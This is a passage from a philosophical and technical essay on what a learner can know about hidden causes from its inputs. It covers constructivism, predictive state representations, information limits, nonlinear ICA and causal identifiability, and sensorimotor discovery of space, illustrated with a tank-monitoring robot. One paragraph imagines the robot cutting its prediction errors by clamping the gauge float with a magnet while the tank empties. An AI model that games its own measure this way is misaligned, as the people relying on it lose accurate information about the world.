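Ernst von Glasersfeld built a general theory of knowledge on similar ideas and called it radical constructivism. He argues in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism* that we can check our perceptions of an apple only against other perceptions, never against the apple as it might be before we perceive it. On his view, knowledge therefore can't aim to match reality. It only has to fit, as a key fits a lock, and keys of many different shapes can open the same lock. We encounter the world itself only where our constructions break down.

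I think it is fair to say that a burglar learns more about the lock than von Glasersfeld allows.

Someone who tries forty keys in a lock and notes which ones turn learns that the lock has one of the shapes that admit those keys and stop the rest. Von Glasersfeld grants that the world's constraints enter experience, but he insists that fit between knowledge and the world never amounts to shared structure. Maturana is less strict, writing that a system that adapts without disintegrating acquires a structure "homomorphic" to its medium, meaning that relations within the system mirror relations within the medium.

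Critics charge that views of this kind undermine the biology they rest on. Maturana argues from facts about neurons that nobody can describe an objective reality. If he is right, his account of neurons doesn't describe one either, and it's unclear why it should persuade anyone. If his account does describe an objective reality, then some biologists have learned about something beyond their own nervous systems. The editors' preface to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* raises the related worry that describing a self-contained system from the outside seems to violate the theory's requirement.

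Maturana replies that all scientific statements, including his own, depend on the person making them, and that his argument holds for observers who share a domain of description. This makes his position consistent but weakens his argument, because a reader can accept everything he reports about neurons without accepting his account of what reporting is, and can still believe that runways exist independently of observers.

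Riegler (2007), in *Is Glasersfeld's Constructivism a Dangerous Intellectual Tendency?*, answers the charge differently, saying that radical constructivism needs no empirical support. He relies on formal models of networks, such as Stuart Kauffman's random networks of on-off nodes. When each of *n* nodes is connected to two others, the activity settles into only about √*n* repeating cycles, without outside guidance. Riegler supposes that an expert's knowledge has 50,000 elements and arrives at roughly 200 recurring trains of thought. But the 50,000 comes from an estimate about human experts, so the argument does have an empirical premise. The argument also shows only that order *can* arise inside a network, not where the order in experience comes from. Riegler quotes a fellow constructivist, Gerhard Roth, who objects that no brain could recognise regularities in sense data that were pure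 chaos.

These objections don't refute von Glasersfeld's point about the apple. It is step 2 in plain words, and it doesn't depend on closed networks or on doubts about whether biology describes anything.

### State as a list of predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh gave the idea a mathematical form in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). Their models contain no hidden states. They start from *tests*, which are sequences of actions and observations, such as "shut the valve, read 'full', shut the valve, read 'full'". The prediction for a test *t* is the probability of getting its observations if the agent takes its actions after the history *h*:

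$$p(t \mid h) = P(o_1 \ldots o_k \mid h,\; a_1 \ldots a_k)$$

A predictive state representation, or PSR, uses a small set of tests whose predictions determine the predictions for all other tests. The agent's state is the list of predicted probabilities for that small set.

The tank makes a convenient example, with the same one-in-ten chance of running low and one-in-five chance of a sticking float. A low tank stays low while the valve is shut. Let *b* be the probability that the tank is full now. For the test "shut the valve, read 'full'", the prediction is

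$$p = 0.9b + 0.2(1 - 0.9b) = 0.2 + 0.72b$$

A PSR drops *b* and keeps only *p*. When the robot shuts the valve and reads "full", Bayes's rule gives the new prediction

$$p' = 1.1 - \frac{0.18}{p}$$

When it reads "low", *p* becomes 0.2. If opening the valve always fills the tank, *p* returns to 0.92 whenever the robot opens it. A robot that begins 90 per cent sure of a full tank has *p* = 0.848, and one "full" reading raises this to about 0.888, which corresponds to the familiar 96 per cent. The robot could estimate the constants 1.1 and 0.18 without knowing anything about tanks, because the probability of two "full" readings in a row is 1.1*p* − 0.18. It would count how often single and double "full" readings follow different histories.

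This single number also does better than a short memory of recent readings. If the gauge reads "low" while the valve is shut, the tank must be low, and it will stay low until the robot opens the valve. The prediction then stays at 0.2, even if the float sticks and the gauge reads "full" five times in a row. A robot that remembers only its last five readings would probably conclude that the tank was full.

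Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that any environment with *n* hidden states has a linear PSR with no more than *n* tests, which computes every other prediction as a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests. Herbert Jaeger described a process, the "probability clock", that three predictive numbers can capture but no finite set of hidden states can. So finite PSRs can predict observations in every environment that finite hidden-state models can, and in some that those models can't.

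PSRs don't represent what lies behind the observations. Like the notation of Lu and colleagues, they don't distinguish the sound tank from the dry one. But rearranging the equation for *p* gives *b* = (*p* − 0.2)/0.72, so as long as the tank is sound, the robot's prediction about its gauge rises and falls exactly with the probability that there is water in the tank. The robot has no symbol for water and has measured every error at the wire, yet an engineer could use its prediction to calculate how likely the tank is to be full.

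### The programme after 2001

Sutton wants knowledge in this form for a practical reason. In his 2001 essay *Verification, The Key to AI*, he argued that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. If a database lists the contents of a house, a person has to correct it when somebody moves the chairs, whereas a robot that stores predictions can find its own mistakes. In 2011 Sutton and colleagues described Horde, a system in which a mobile robot learned many predictions about its own sensor readings in parallel. Ring's layered forecasts and the Alberta Plan continue this work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect AI agents to learn mainly from their own interactions and less from human-produced data.

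Researchers within the programme have raised some of the difficulties themselves. In *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020), Kearney, Koop and Pilarski use a thought experiment and an agent in the video game Minecraft to show that a prediction's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness, so an agent can't decide which predictions are worth making just by scoring the ones it has. They recommend also checking whether the features an agent uses are relevant to what it is predicting.

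### Chisholm's objection

The philosopher C. I. Lewis held a similar view of human knowledge in the 1940s. He thought a statement about a physical thing entails statements about experience. For example, "There is a doorknob in front of me" entails that if I seem to see a doorknob, and seem to reach out and grasp it, then in all probability I will seem to feel it. Ring's account of the keys in a pocket has the same form.

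Roderick Chisholm replied in *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948) with a short logical argument. Let *P* be the statement about the doorknob and *R* the statement about experience. If *P* entails *R*, then *P* together with any further statement must also entail *R*, because adding a premise never cancels an entailment. Let *S* be the statement that this person never feels anything when seeming to grasp things. *S* is compatible with *P*, since a doorknob can be in front of somebody with no feeling in their hands. But *P* and *S* together imply that *R* is false, so *P* doesn't entail *R*. To derive a statement about experience from *P*, one has to add that the conditions of perception are normal. Those conditions involve hands, nerves and lighting, which are also physical things, so trying to translate them into experience raises the same problem again.

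Lewis answered that his statements about experience were only probable, and that a probability can change with new information. This blocks the simple form of the argument, because a full tank can make a "full" reading likely even though a full tank with a cut wire does not. But the probability then depends on how often wires break, so it still relies on the conditions of perception as background.

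The objection damages the view that "my keys are in my pocket" *means* that I will detect them if I reach in. It also damages Sutton's statement that everything we know about the world is a fact about our experience, if he intends a claim about meaning. It does not affect PSRs, because the robot computes *p* from its history of actions and readings, and nobody has to derive *p* from the sentence "the tank is full" or claim that the two are equivalent. A broken wire would be another source of variation in the readings, which a larger set of tests might capture.

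A defender could give up translating single statements and say that only a whole body of belief has consequences for experience. "The tank is full", "the wire is sound" and "the float moves freely" together predict a reading, and when the prediction fails, any of the three may be false. Quine held a version of this position, and it is reasonable. It keeps step 2, because beliefs are still checked at the inputs. But it removes the easiest route to step 4, because we can no longer tell what a single belief is about by asking which input would check it.

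### Error at the wire and success at the tank

Vakarelov's *The cognitive agent* (2011) proposes a different way of judging a learner. It holds that the function of cognition is to increase the correlation between the environment and an agent's internal information, so that the agent can choose better actions. An engineer who adopts this standard would check the robot's states against the water, as the technician does with the dipstick.

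The robot's errors and the engineer's will often decrease together, as they did when *p* rose and fell with the chance of a full tank. But the robot could also reduce its own errors by holding the float at the top with a magnet. It would then correctly predict a reading of 10 every time, even as the household emptied the tank.

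## What inputs can settle about hidden causes

The readings carry no information about the water when the magnet is in place, and some when it isn't, though less than a dipstick would give. Using information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, we can measure these differences and state exactly how much a learner can find out from a given set of inputs.

### A limit on what a learner can find out

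Let *W* be the state of the world beyond the boundary, *S* the inputs and *M* the learner's state after learning. The entropy *H*(*W*) measures uncertainty about *W* in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mutual information between *W* and *S* is the average amount by which knowing *S* reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(W;S) = H(W) - H(W \mid S)$$

Suppose the learner starts with no information about *W*, and *W* can affect *M* only through *S*. Then the data-processing inequality holds:

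$$I(W;M) \le I(W;S)$$

The proof takes one line. There are two ways to split up the information that *S* and *M* jointly carry about *W*:

$$I(W;S) + I(W;M \mid S) = I(W;M) + I(W;S \mid M)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because *M* adds no information about *W* for anyone who already knows *S*. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*W*;*M*) can't exceed *I*(*W*;*S*).

Suppose a house has two tanks, each equally likely to be full or low, independently of the other. That makes four equally likely states, or two bits of uncertainty. A robot has one accurate gauge, fixed to the left tank, which reads either "full" or "low". The reading gives the robot one bit. While the levels stay the same, neither more computation nor more readings from that gauge will give it the second bit, which is whether the right tank is full or low.

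Now suppose the robot gets an arm that can move the gauge to the right-hand tank. Two readings give it both bits, so it can tell all four states apart. But it has to remember what the arm did. If it forgets which tank each reading came from, it can't tell "left full, right low" from the reverse, and it ends up with 1.5 bits on average.

Moving the gauge doesn't break the inequality, because it adds to *S*. For an agent that chooses each action *A* in the light of its past inputs and actions, the limit is a sum over time:

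$$I(W;M) \le \sum_t I(W; S_t \mid \text{past}, A_t)$$

The actions contribute no information of their own, since the agent had only its past to base them on. They determine which input comes next, and so how much the agent can gain from it. (If the actions also change the world, as opening a valve does, *W* should stand for the state at the start.)

Built-in knowledge raises the limit in two ways. If *B* is the learner's state before any inputs arrive, then

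$$I(W;M) \le I(W;B) + I(W;S \mid B)$$

The first term is the information about the world that a designer or natural selection supplied. The second can be larger than *I*(*W*;*S*), because some knowledge makes the inputs more informative. Suppose an installer connects the gauge backwards half the time. A reading of "full" is then as likely to come from a low tank as from a full one, so the readings alone carry no information about the water. A note in the robot's memory of which way the wires go also carries no information about the water by itself, but the note and a reading together give one bit.

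This limit applies to information about *W*, the world beyond the boundary, and a learner with a decent sensor can have plenty of that information. The limit therefore doesn't support the strong claim, though people sometimes take it that way.

### Worlds that give the same inputs

The sound tank and the dry one with the deceptive circuit produce the same readings, so no reading can change how likely the robot thinks one is relative to the other. If it starts out thinking the sound tank is nine times as likely, the odds will stay at 9 to 1.

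Even a slight difference between the worlds would change this. If one gauge read "full" 50 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent, with independent readings, about 22,000 readings would typically be enough to shift the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong tank to 9 to 1 against it.

Fixed odds don't imply fixed probabilities, either. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that its tank is sound, a 5 per cent chance that it is dry, and a 50 per cent chance that it has a slow leak. If the readings rule out the leak, the first two probabilities double to 90 and 10 per cent, while the odds between them stay at 9 to 1.

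The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, turn this idea into mathematics. Starting from a world state *w*, a fixed sequence of actions *a* produces some distribution over sequences of sensor readings, which we can write as *P*ᵃ(*w*). Two states are equivalent for the agent if

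$$P^{a}(w) = P^{a}(w') \quad \text{for every sequence of actions } a$$

A *distinction* is a set of world states, such as all those in which the left tank is full. The agent's Umwelt is the σ-algebra that these distributions generate. This is the smallest collection of distinctions that captures every difference between the distributions and is closed under complements and countable unions. If there are finitely many states, it consists of all possible unions of classes of equivalent states. The robot with the fixed gauge has two classes and therefore four distinctions, including the trivial ones that contain every state or none. With the movable gauge, it has four classes and sixteen distinctions.

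Ay and Löhr give an example with five states and an agent that can only watch. States 1, 4 and 5 produce a 0 or a 1 at random, state 2 always produces 0, and state 3 always produces 1. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, both of those lead to state 4, and the system never leaves state 4 or 5 once it is there. An agent that starts in state 1 receives a string of random digits, as it would in state 4 or 5, so the three states are equivalent to the agent. An outside observer who knows how the states follow one another has a reason to separate state 1 from state 4, because only state 1 leads to states 2 and 3.

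Ay and Löhr prove that, in worlds that meet certain continuity and compactness conditions, some alternative set of laws produces exactly the same inputs using only the agent's own distinctions. They call such a model perfect for the agent's possible observations, though it may be wrong about everything else.

The definition specifies which odds can change, but not by how much. An agent that starts in state 2 receives a 0 and then random digits. The 0 doubles its odds on state 2 over state 4, and the later digits don't change them. The two states count as distinguishable even though an agent that starts in state 2 will never be sure that it did.

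Under the definition, an agent that watches without acting can have a rich Umwelt, but one that acts without sensors has none, because only an outside observer can see what it does. Mathematically, every distinction in an Umwelt is a set of world states. A defender of step 4 could instead describe the class of states 1, 4 and 5 as "whatever gives random digits". The formalism permits that description too, so it doesn't determine what the agent's states are about.

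### The spaceship beyond the horizon

Bayes's rule doesn't determine whether the robot should start at 9 to 1 or at even odds, and no input can change the odds between equivalent worlds. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* that these starting odds can be very lopsided. Suppose a spaceship leaves at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant supercluster of galaxies. By the time it arrives, the expansion of the universe will have accelerated so much that no message from it can ever reach Earth. One hypothesis is that the colonists go on with their lives, and another is that the ship vanishes as soon as it is out of reach. The two are observationally equivalent for everyone on Earth, though not for the colonists.

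Yudkowsky considers the first hypothesis far more probable because the known laws of physics imply it, whereas the second requires an extra law. He relies on Solomonoff induction and minimum message length, two formal versions of Occam's razor that measure a theory's complexity by how long it takes to state. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. Adding a billion galaxies doesn't make a theory longer if the same equations describe them, but adding a law about vanishing spaceships does. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to only about three bits, and it is hard to see how anyone could state such a law in so few.

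Yudkowsky separates "implied" invisible things, which follow from well-tested laws, from "additional" ones, such as a speck of dust supposed, for no reason, to lie in the path of a departing photon. The evidence supports the laws, and anyone who accepts them should accept what they imply. *The Fabric of Real Things* applies a similar idea to meaning. He says there that the statement that some particles in the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003 is meaningful but false, although nobody will ever be able to test it. If he is right, two worlds can really differ even if no observation ever reveals it, contrary to the idea that Ring traces to William James.

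One reader of the essay on invisible things objected that there is no point in arguing with somebody who denies the existence of everything out of reach, since that person expects the same experiences as Yudkowsky. Another noted that the conservation of energy rests on observation, and concluded that it can't count against a disappearance. A third complained that simulating a region of space requires the positions of its particles as well as the laws, so the positions should count towards a theory's length. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he counts the positions whenever a theory's predictions are sensitive to them.

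A more serious difficulty is that the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could invent a language with a very short word for "vanishes on passing out of reach" and a long expression for "carries on". Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of every theory by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. Enough data will outweigh this amount when theories make different predictions, but no data can when their predictions are the same, so the choice of language could permanently decide between them.

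Simplicity seems to be a good reason to believe in the colonists, rather than only a convention. People who use simple laws to predict tomorrow's readings already treat simplicity as a guide to how things are, and they would need a reason to stop at the horizon. Physics doesn't seem to provide one, since each observer has a different horizon and Earth passes out of the colony's reach too. But a learner brings this reason to its inputs rather than getting it from them. Simplicity has a record of success only where theories made different predictions, so somebody who values it purely for that record can consistently suspend judgement about the ship.

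### Causes that inputs can fix

Vanishing spaceships may give the impression that step 3 concerns only far-fetched cases. Statisticians meet the same problem in everyday data, where they ask whether the observations are enough to fix the parameters of a model. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as *identifiable* if different parameter values always give different distributions of observations:

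$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

The bias of an ordinary coin is identifiable because the proportion of heads approaches it in the long run. Suppose that a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ. It is 69 per cent when μ is 1 and σ is 2, and also when μ is 2 and σ is 4. Someone who sees only the reported heads and tails can therefore identify the ratio but not μ or σ separately.

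The classic failure involves two hidden causes. Suppose the water level *L* and the water temperature *T* vary independently, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in suitable units. Their joint density is

$$p(L,T) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(L^2+T^2)/2}$$

The robot has two sensors, and each responds to a mixture of both causes:

$$x_1 = \frac{L+T}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{L-T}{\sqrt2}$$

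Since *x*₁² + *x*₂² = *L*² + *T*², the two readings have the same joint density as the level and the temperature, so they too look like independent Gaussian causes. One learner could treat the first sensor as a pure level gauge and the second as a thermometer, while another could treat both as equal mixtures, and both learners would fit the data equally well. When level and temperature are both 1, the first learner will conclude that the level is 1.41 and the temperature is 0. Any other rotation of the two causes also fits, no matter how long the record is.

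This failure happens only with Gaussian causes. Suppose the level and the temperature are each either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each time, one of the two readings is zero and the other is either √2 or −√2. The readings depend on each other, so they can't be the independent causes, and the learner can look for the rotation that makes them independent.

This method is independent component analysis, or ICA. According to a theorem by Pierre Comon, restated in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), ICA works if the causes are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the mixing is linear and invertible. The basic model also has no noise and as many inputs as causes. The order, scale and sign of the causes remain ambiguous, so the robot wouldn't know which cause was the level, or whether +1 meant high or low.

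### Two impossibility results

Real sensors are seldom linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, there are always infinitely many solutions. The full version of their paper appeared in 1999. The underlying trick goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952. For any two variables *x*₁ and *x*₂, define

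$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1)$$

Doctors' growth charts for children do the same thing. If *x*₁ is a child's age and *x*₂ is height, *g* is the child's height percentile for their age. Four-year-olds and ten-year-olds are equally likely to be above the 70th percentile for their own age, so the percentile is independent of age. Someone who knows only that the hidden causes are independent could therefore propose age and height-for-age as the causes, or equally height and age-for-height. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could then count as one of the independent causes.

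Non-Gaussian causes don't help here. As *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains, one can reshape each cause into a Gaussian, rotate the results and reshape them back, without changing any of the distributions.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, brought the problem to the attention of people who train neural networks. Many of them hoped that a network could learn a "disentangled" representation of unlabelled images, in which changing one factor, such as an object's colour, changes only one number. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. So for any model with disentangled factors, an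 entangled model exists that generates the same images with the same probabilities. They also tested more than 12,000 trained models and found no reliable way to pick out the disentangled ones without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

These results differ from the information limit because the mixing functions here are invertible, so the inputs contain all the information about the hidden causes. For example, age and height-for-age together determine height, and height and age-for-height together determine age. A learner can therefore have all this information and still be unable to tell which quantities in the world produced its inputs. Locatello and colleagues say the task may be feasible in practice, because the real world may have structure that a learner with suitable built-in assumptions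 can exploit.

### Help from time and changing conditions

Both impossibility results treat the observations as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In real life, today's water level resembles yesterday's, and conditions change from season to season. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved in 2016 and 2017 that either kind of structure can be enough to identify the hidden causes.

Their 2017 theorem covers causes that are independent of each other but each depend on their own past values. If these dependencies are strong enough and sufficiently non-Gaussian, the inputs determine the causes, except for their order and a monotonic rescaling of each. The extra information comes from requiring the level now to be independent of the temperature at every earlier and later time, as well as at the same moment.

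The 2016 theorem uses changing conditions. Suppose the level fluctuates most in summer and the temperature in winter, and the robot knows which season each reading comes from. The log density of its readings in any season is the sum of the log densities of the hidden causes and a term for how the sensors stretch and squeeze those causes. If the sensors stay the same, so does this last term, and subtracting one season from another removes it:

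$$\log p_\tau(x) - \log p_0(x) = \sum_i (\lambda_{\tau,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\, q_i(s_i) + c_\tau$$

Here *s*ᵢ is a hidden cause and *q*ᵢ is a fixed function of it. For each season, λ describes the conditions and *c* is a constant. If there are more seasons than causes, and the seasons vary enough, one can solve these equations for the *q*ᵢ up to a linear mixture. Linear ICA then separates the *q*ᵢ, provided the causes are also independent over the whole record. If only the variances change, *q*ᵢ is the square of the cause, so the robot can learn how far the level is from average but not whether it is above or below.

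The season is an example of an auxiliary variable, an extra observation of the conditions under which the learner's other inputs arose. Any such variable will do if it changes the causes enough. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) mentions time segments, class labels and experimental conditions. *TRACE* (2026) combines the two ideas for causes that evolve over time under several regimes, and again recovers them up to order and monotonic rescaling. All of this fits the weak claim, since the auxiliary variable is one more input. But the robot now knows about separate causes outside the boundary as well as how its readings vary, assuming its sensors work the same way in summer and winter.

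### Causes that affect each other

Hidden causes often depend on one another, as when the household's use of water affects the level. *Causal representation learning* aims to recover both the hidden variables and the graph of which affects which. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes that exact recovery is generally impossible without assumptions. Researchers therefore aim to recover each variable up to relabelling and rescaling or, failing that, to separate groups of variables.

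Most of the recent theorems rely on interventions. A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, as when someone refills the tank to a random level every hour, regardless of how much water the household has used. A *soft* intervention only changes how the variable responds to its causes. The learner receives a separate data set, or environment, for each set of conditions, and often doesn't know what was changed in it. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Chandler Squires and colleagues showed in 2023 that one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough for linear systems, and that fewer are not enough in the worst case.

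von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, dropped linearity altogether. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, managed without perfect interventions, which are hard to arrange in fields such as genetics. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, went back to linear systems to reduce the number of environments and to bound the errors that come from limited data.

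| Result | Mixing and causal model | Data required | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Both smooth, otherwise unrestricted | Undisturbed data, plus one perfect intervention on each variable | Order (where the graph allows it) and rescaling of each variable |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any known number | As above | Two different perfect interventions on each variable, in known pairs | As above |
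| Ng and colleagues | Smooth mixing; nonlinear effects plus Gaussian noise | Many environments, with soft or perfect interventions on any number of variables at once | Order, rescaling, and some mixing of a variable with its causes |
| Lee and colleagues | Both linear | Undisturbed data, plus about log *d* sets of interventions on *d* variables, at two noise levels | Order and scale |

All four theorems assume that the mixing is invertible and the same in every environment. The first three also assume that causal influences never cancel exactly, and the two-variable theorem rules out certain finely tuned coincidences between the undisturbed system and the interventions. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) recover the graph for a class of measurement models from at most one unknown intervention per variable, without knowing the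 number of hidden variables in advance.

The data requirements vary widely. When two hidden variables both affect a third, Ng and colleagues' formula requires at least 18 environments. They can then recover the whole graph and each of the two causes separately, but their estimate of the third variable may be a mixture of all three. Lee and colleagues require that, for any two variables, one environment includes an intervention on the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Thirteen environments with well-chosen combinations of interventions can achieve this for 1,000 variables, but their method requires everything to be linear.

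More experiments of the same kind won't remove the remaining ambiguity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for every intervention on the true variables, an equally simple intervention on the relabelled and rescaled versions has the same effect on the inputs. They also prove that the strength of each causal influence, measured in terms of information, is the same in all the equivalent solutions. A learner can therefore find out how strongly one hidden variable affects another without knowing their units.

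### How much the assumptions carry

The theorems refute a simple argument for the strong claim, namely that a learner whose only evidence is its inputs can learn only about patterns in those inputs. Under the stated assumptions, the patterns determine the number on a hidden scale, except for how the scale is labelled. But inputs can't fully justify those assumptions, so a defender of the strong claim can fairly ask where they come from. If the robot's sensors drift with the seasons, the subtraction that removed their distortions no longer works, and the robot may have no way to notice.

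Invertibility is the most demanding assumption. It requires every difference in the hidden causes to make some difference to the inputs, so many-to-one sensors such as the robot's original gauge don't meet it. A history of readings or a second sensor may help to distinguish a full tank from a jammed float, but the theorems apply only once the inputs are rich enough.

The robot also can't learn from its inputs what its variables are made of. A robot that satisfied every assumption could discover a hidden variable that rises when the valve opens and falls when somebody runs a bath. In a working tank, that variable is the height of the water. If the tank is dry and a circuit imitates a full tank thoroughly enough, some number stored in the circuit rises and falls in the same way and fits the robot's discovery just as well.

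## How an agent with unknown sensors can discover space

A robot that finds a hidden variable behind its readings may still not know whether the variable is water or a number in a circuit. Space is a good test of how much such an agent can learn, because no sensor detects it directly. A camera measures brightness and a muscle sense measures tension, and an agent that doesn't know what its sensors are can't read a position directly from either. Since the early 2000s, a group of researchers, mainly in Paris, has studied whether simulated agents of this kind can work out that they live in space and how many dimensions it has.

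### Changes that an agent can cancel

Suppose a red ball in front of you moves a metre to the left. The image on your retina changes, but you can bring the old image back by stepping a metre to the left. If the ball turns blue instead, no step will undo the change. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré based an account of space on this difference. Changes of position and changes of state both alter our impressions, but we can correct only changes of position by moving.

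Two displacements may have nothing in common as sensations. A red ball moving left doesn't look like a blue box moving left, and we call the two displacements the same only because the same movement of the body corrects both. Poincaré concluded that the concept of space comes from the laws by which sensations follow one another, and that no single sensation could supply it. In an article in *The Monist*, he argued that somebody whose retina could not move would have no basis for comparing distances on it. We can say that the distance from A to B equals the distance from C to D because a slight movement of the eye carries the image at A to C and the image at B to D.

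On this account, a motionless being could never acquire the concept of space. The account also allows for other geometries. Poincaré imagined a world inside a sphere that is hottest at the centre and at absolute zero at the edge, where the length of every object is proportional to its temperature. The inhabitants' legs and rulers get shorter as they walk outwards, so they never reach the edge and believe their world is infinite. If light also bends in a suitable way, they can cancel displacements by moving, as we can, but their displacements follow the laws of a non-Euclidean geometry.

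In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë published a general theory of perception in the same spirit. They held that perceiving means mastering *sensorimotor contingencies*, the regular ways in which an agent's movements change its inputs. *Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a sensor placed over a drawn figure. The input stays the same when the sensor slides along a straight line or turns about the centre of a circle. An agent could therefore tell lines from circles by which of its movements leave the input unchanged, without knowing what kind of sensor it has.

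### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested something close to Poincaré's claim about the motionless being, in the experiment that Maturana later cited. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while a mechanism carried the other around, giving it equivalent visual stimulation. Later, the kittens that had walked reached out a paw when approaching a surface, blinked normally and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The kittens that had been carried did none of these things reliably. According to Bermejo and colleagues (2020), Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial to the development of visual perception.

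Two of the passive kittens developed normal responses after two more days in the light, so the carousel is unlikely to have damaged their eyes. But all the tests required a bodily response, and a kitten that saw the drop but had never learned how to respond to it might also have failed. The experiment therefore supports Poincaré on the importance of movement, but it does not settle whether the passive kittens lacked a concept of space.

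Sensory substitution devices replace one sense with another, for example by turning a camera's picture into a pattern of touches on the skin. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2015), Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues cite experiments with such devices as further evidence that active movement matters, and use a toy example to explain why it should. An agent with two light sensors slides along a line among five lamps, and its pairs of readings trace out a curve. If somebody rearranges the lamps, the same slide produces a completely different curve. It is hard to find anything in the readings alone that stays the same and could correspond to the line, so it is better to look at the link between the agent's motor commands and its readings.

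### The rat with 300 unlabelled inputs

In *Is there something out there?* (2003), Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal turned Poincaré's idea into a calculation that a simulated organism used to find the dimension of the group of rigid movements in its space. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues then developed a more robust method in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors* and tried it on a simulated rat's head.

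The rat has two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers, which together produce 90 signals. The simulation mixes these at random into 300 inputs for the algorithm. The algorithm outputs 300 numbers, which another random mixture turns into 16 settings. Six settings control the position and orientation of the head. The other ten control the eyes, with three for each eye's direction, one for its pupil and one for its eyelids. The surroundings consist of nine light sources. The algorithm is not told which numbers come from the eyes, or that there are eyes.

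The agent's inputs are *S* = φ(*M*, *E*), where *M* is the motor outputs, *E* is the state of the environment, and φ is an unknown function. The method has three steps.

1. Keep the lights still and vary the motor outputs slightly around some starting posture. The resulting changes in the inputs fill a space of possible changes, *T*ₘ. It had 14 dimensions instead of 16, because for each eye, narrowing the pupil and lowering the eyelids have the same effect of letting in less light.
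2. Hold the motor outputs constant and let the lights move. The resulting changes fill another space, *T*ₑ. It had 27 dimensions, since each of the nine lights can move in three directions.
3. Find the changes that belong to both spaces. If there were none, the two spaces together would have 14 + 27 = 41 dimensions. They had only 35, so the overlap has six:

$$\dim(T_M \cap T_E) = \dim T_M + \dim T_E - \dim(T_M + T_E) = 14 + 27 - 35 = 6$$

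The overlap contains the changes that both the rat's movements and the world can produce, which are the ones Poincaré described. Shifting the head a centimetre to the left has the same effect on the inputs as shifting all nine lights a centimetre to the right. Rolling one eye is not in the overlap, because no movement of the lights would change that eye's picture in the same way without changing anything else. Moving a single light is not in the overlap either, because the rat cannot produce the same change by moving.

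A rigid body in three-dimensional space can move in exactly six independent ways, three translations and three rotations. In a plane it can move in only three. When the algorithm sent the commands it had found, the rat's head moved as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and lids in an uncoordinated way.

Scrambling the inputs does not matter, because any reversible recoding transforms both spaces in the same way and preserves their overlap. Philipona and colleagues compare this to using an unknown light meter near a single lamp. The readings depend on the meter, but each meter gives the same reading at equal distances from the lamp.

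### What the calculation requires

The method works only if the inputs reveal every change in the environment while the sensors stay still. The robot with the tank fails this condition because its reading stays at 10 when the float jams and the water drains away. Poor inputs can also make too many changes look alike. A robot whose only input is one light meter can cancel a lamp's dimming by moving closer to it, so it would count the dimming as a change of position. The rat avoids this mistake because very few changes can cancel one another across 300 inputs at once. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), by Terekhov and O'Regan, cites a possible biological parallel, in which kittens raised among vertical stripes were blind to the movement of horizontal objects, and vice versa.

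The first step also requires the rat's surroundings to stay still, so the experimenters kept them still. *Grounding Perception* describes an agent that doesn't have this help. The agent turns a distance sensor in front of a wall that sometimes moves, and it groups together the experiences that readily lead to one another. It found 15 groups when the wall had 15 positions. A jump between groups that no command can produce then counts as a change in something external. This works only if the agent moves more often than the wall does. If the wall never moved, the agent could predict everything from its own commands and would have no reason to suppose there was an environment.

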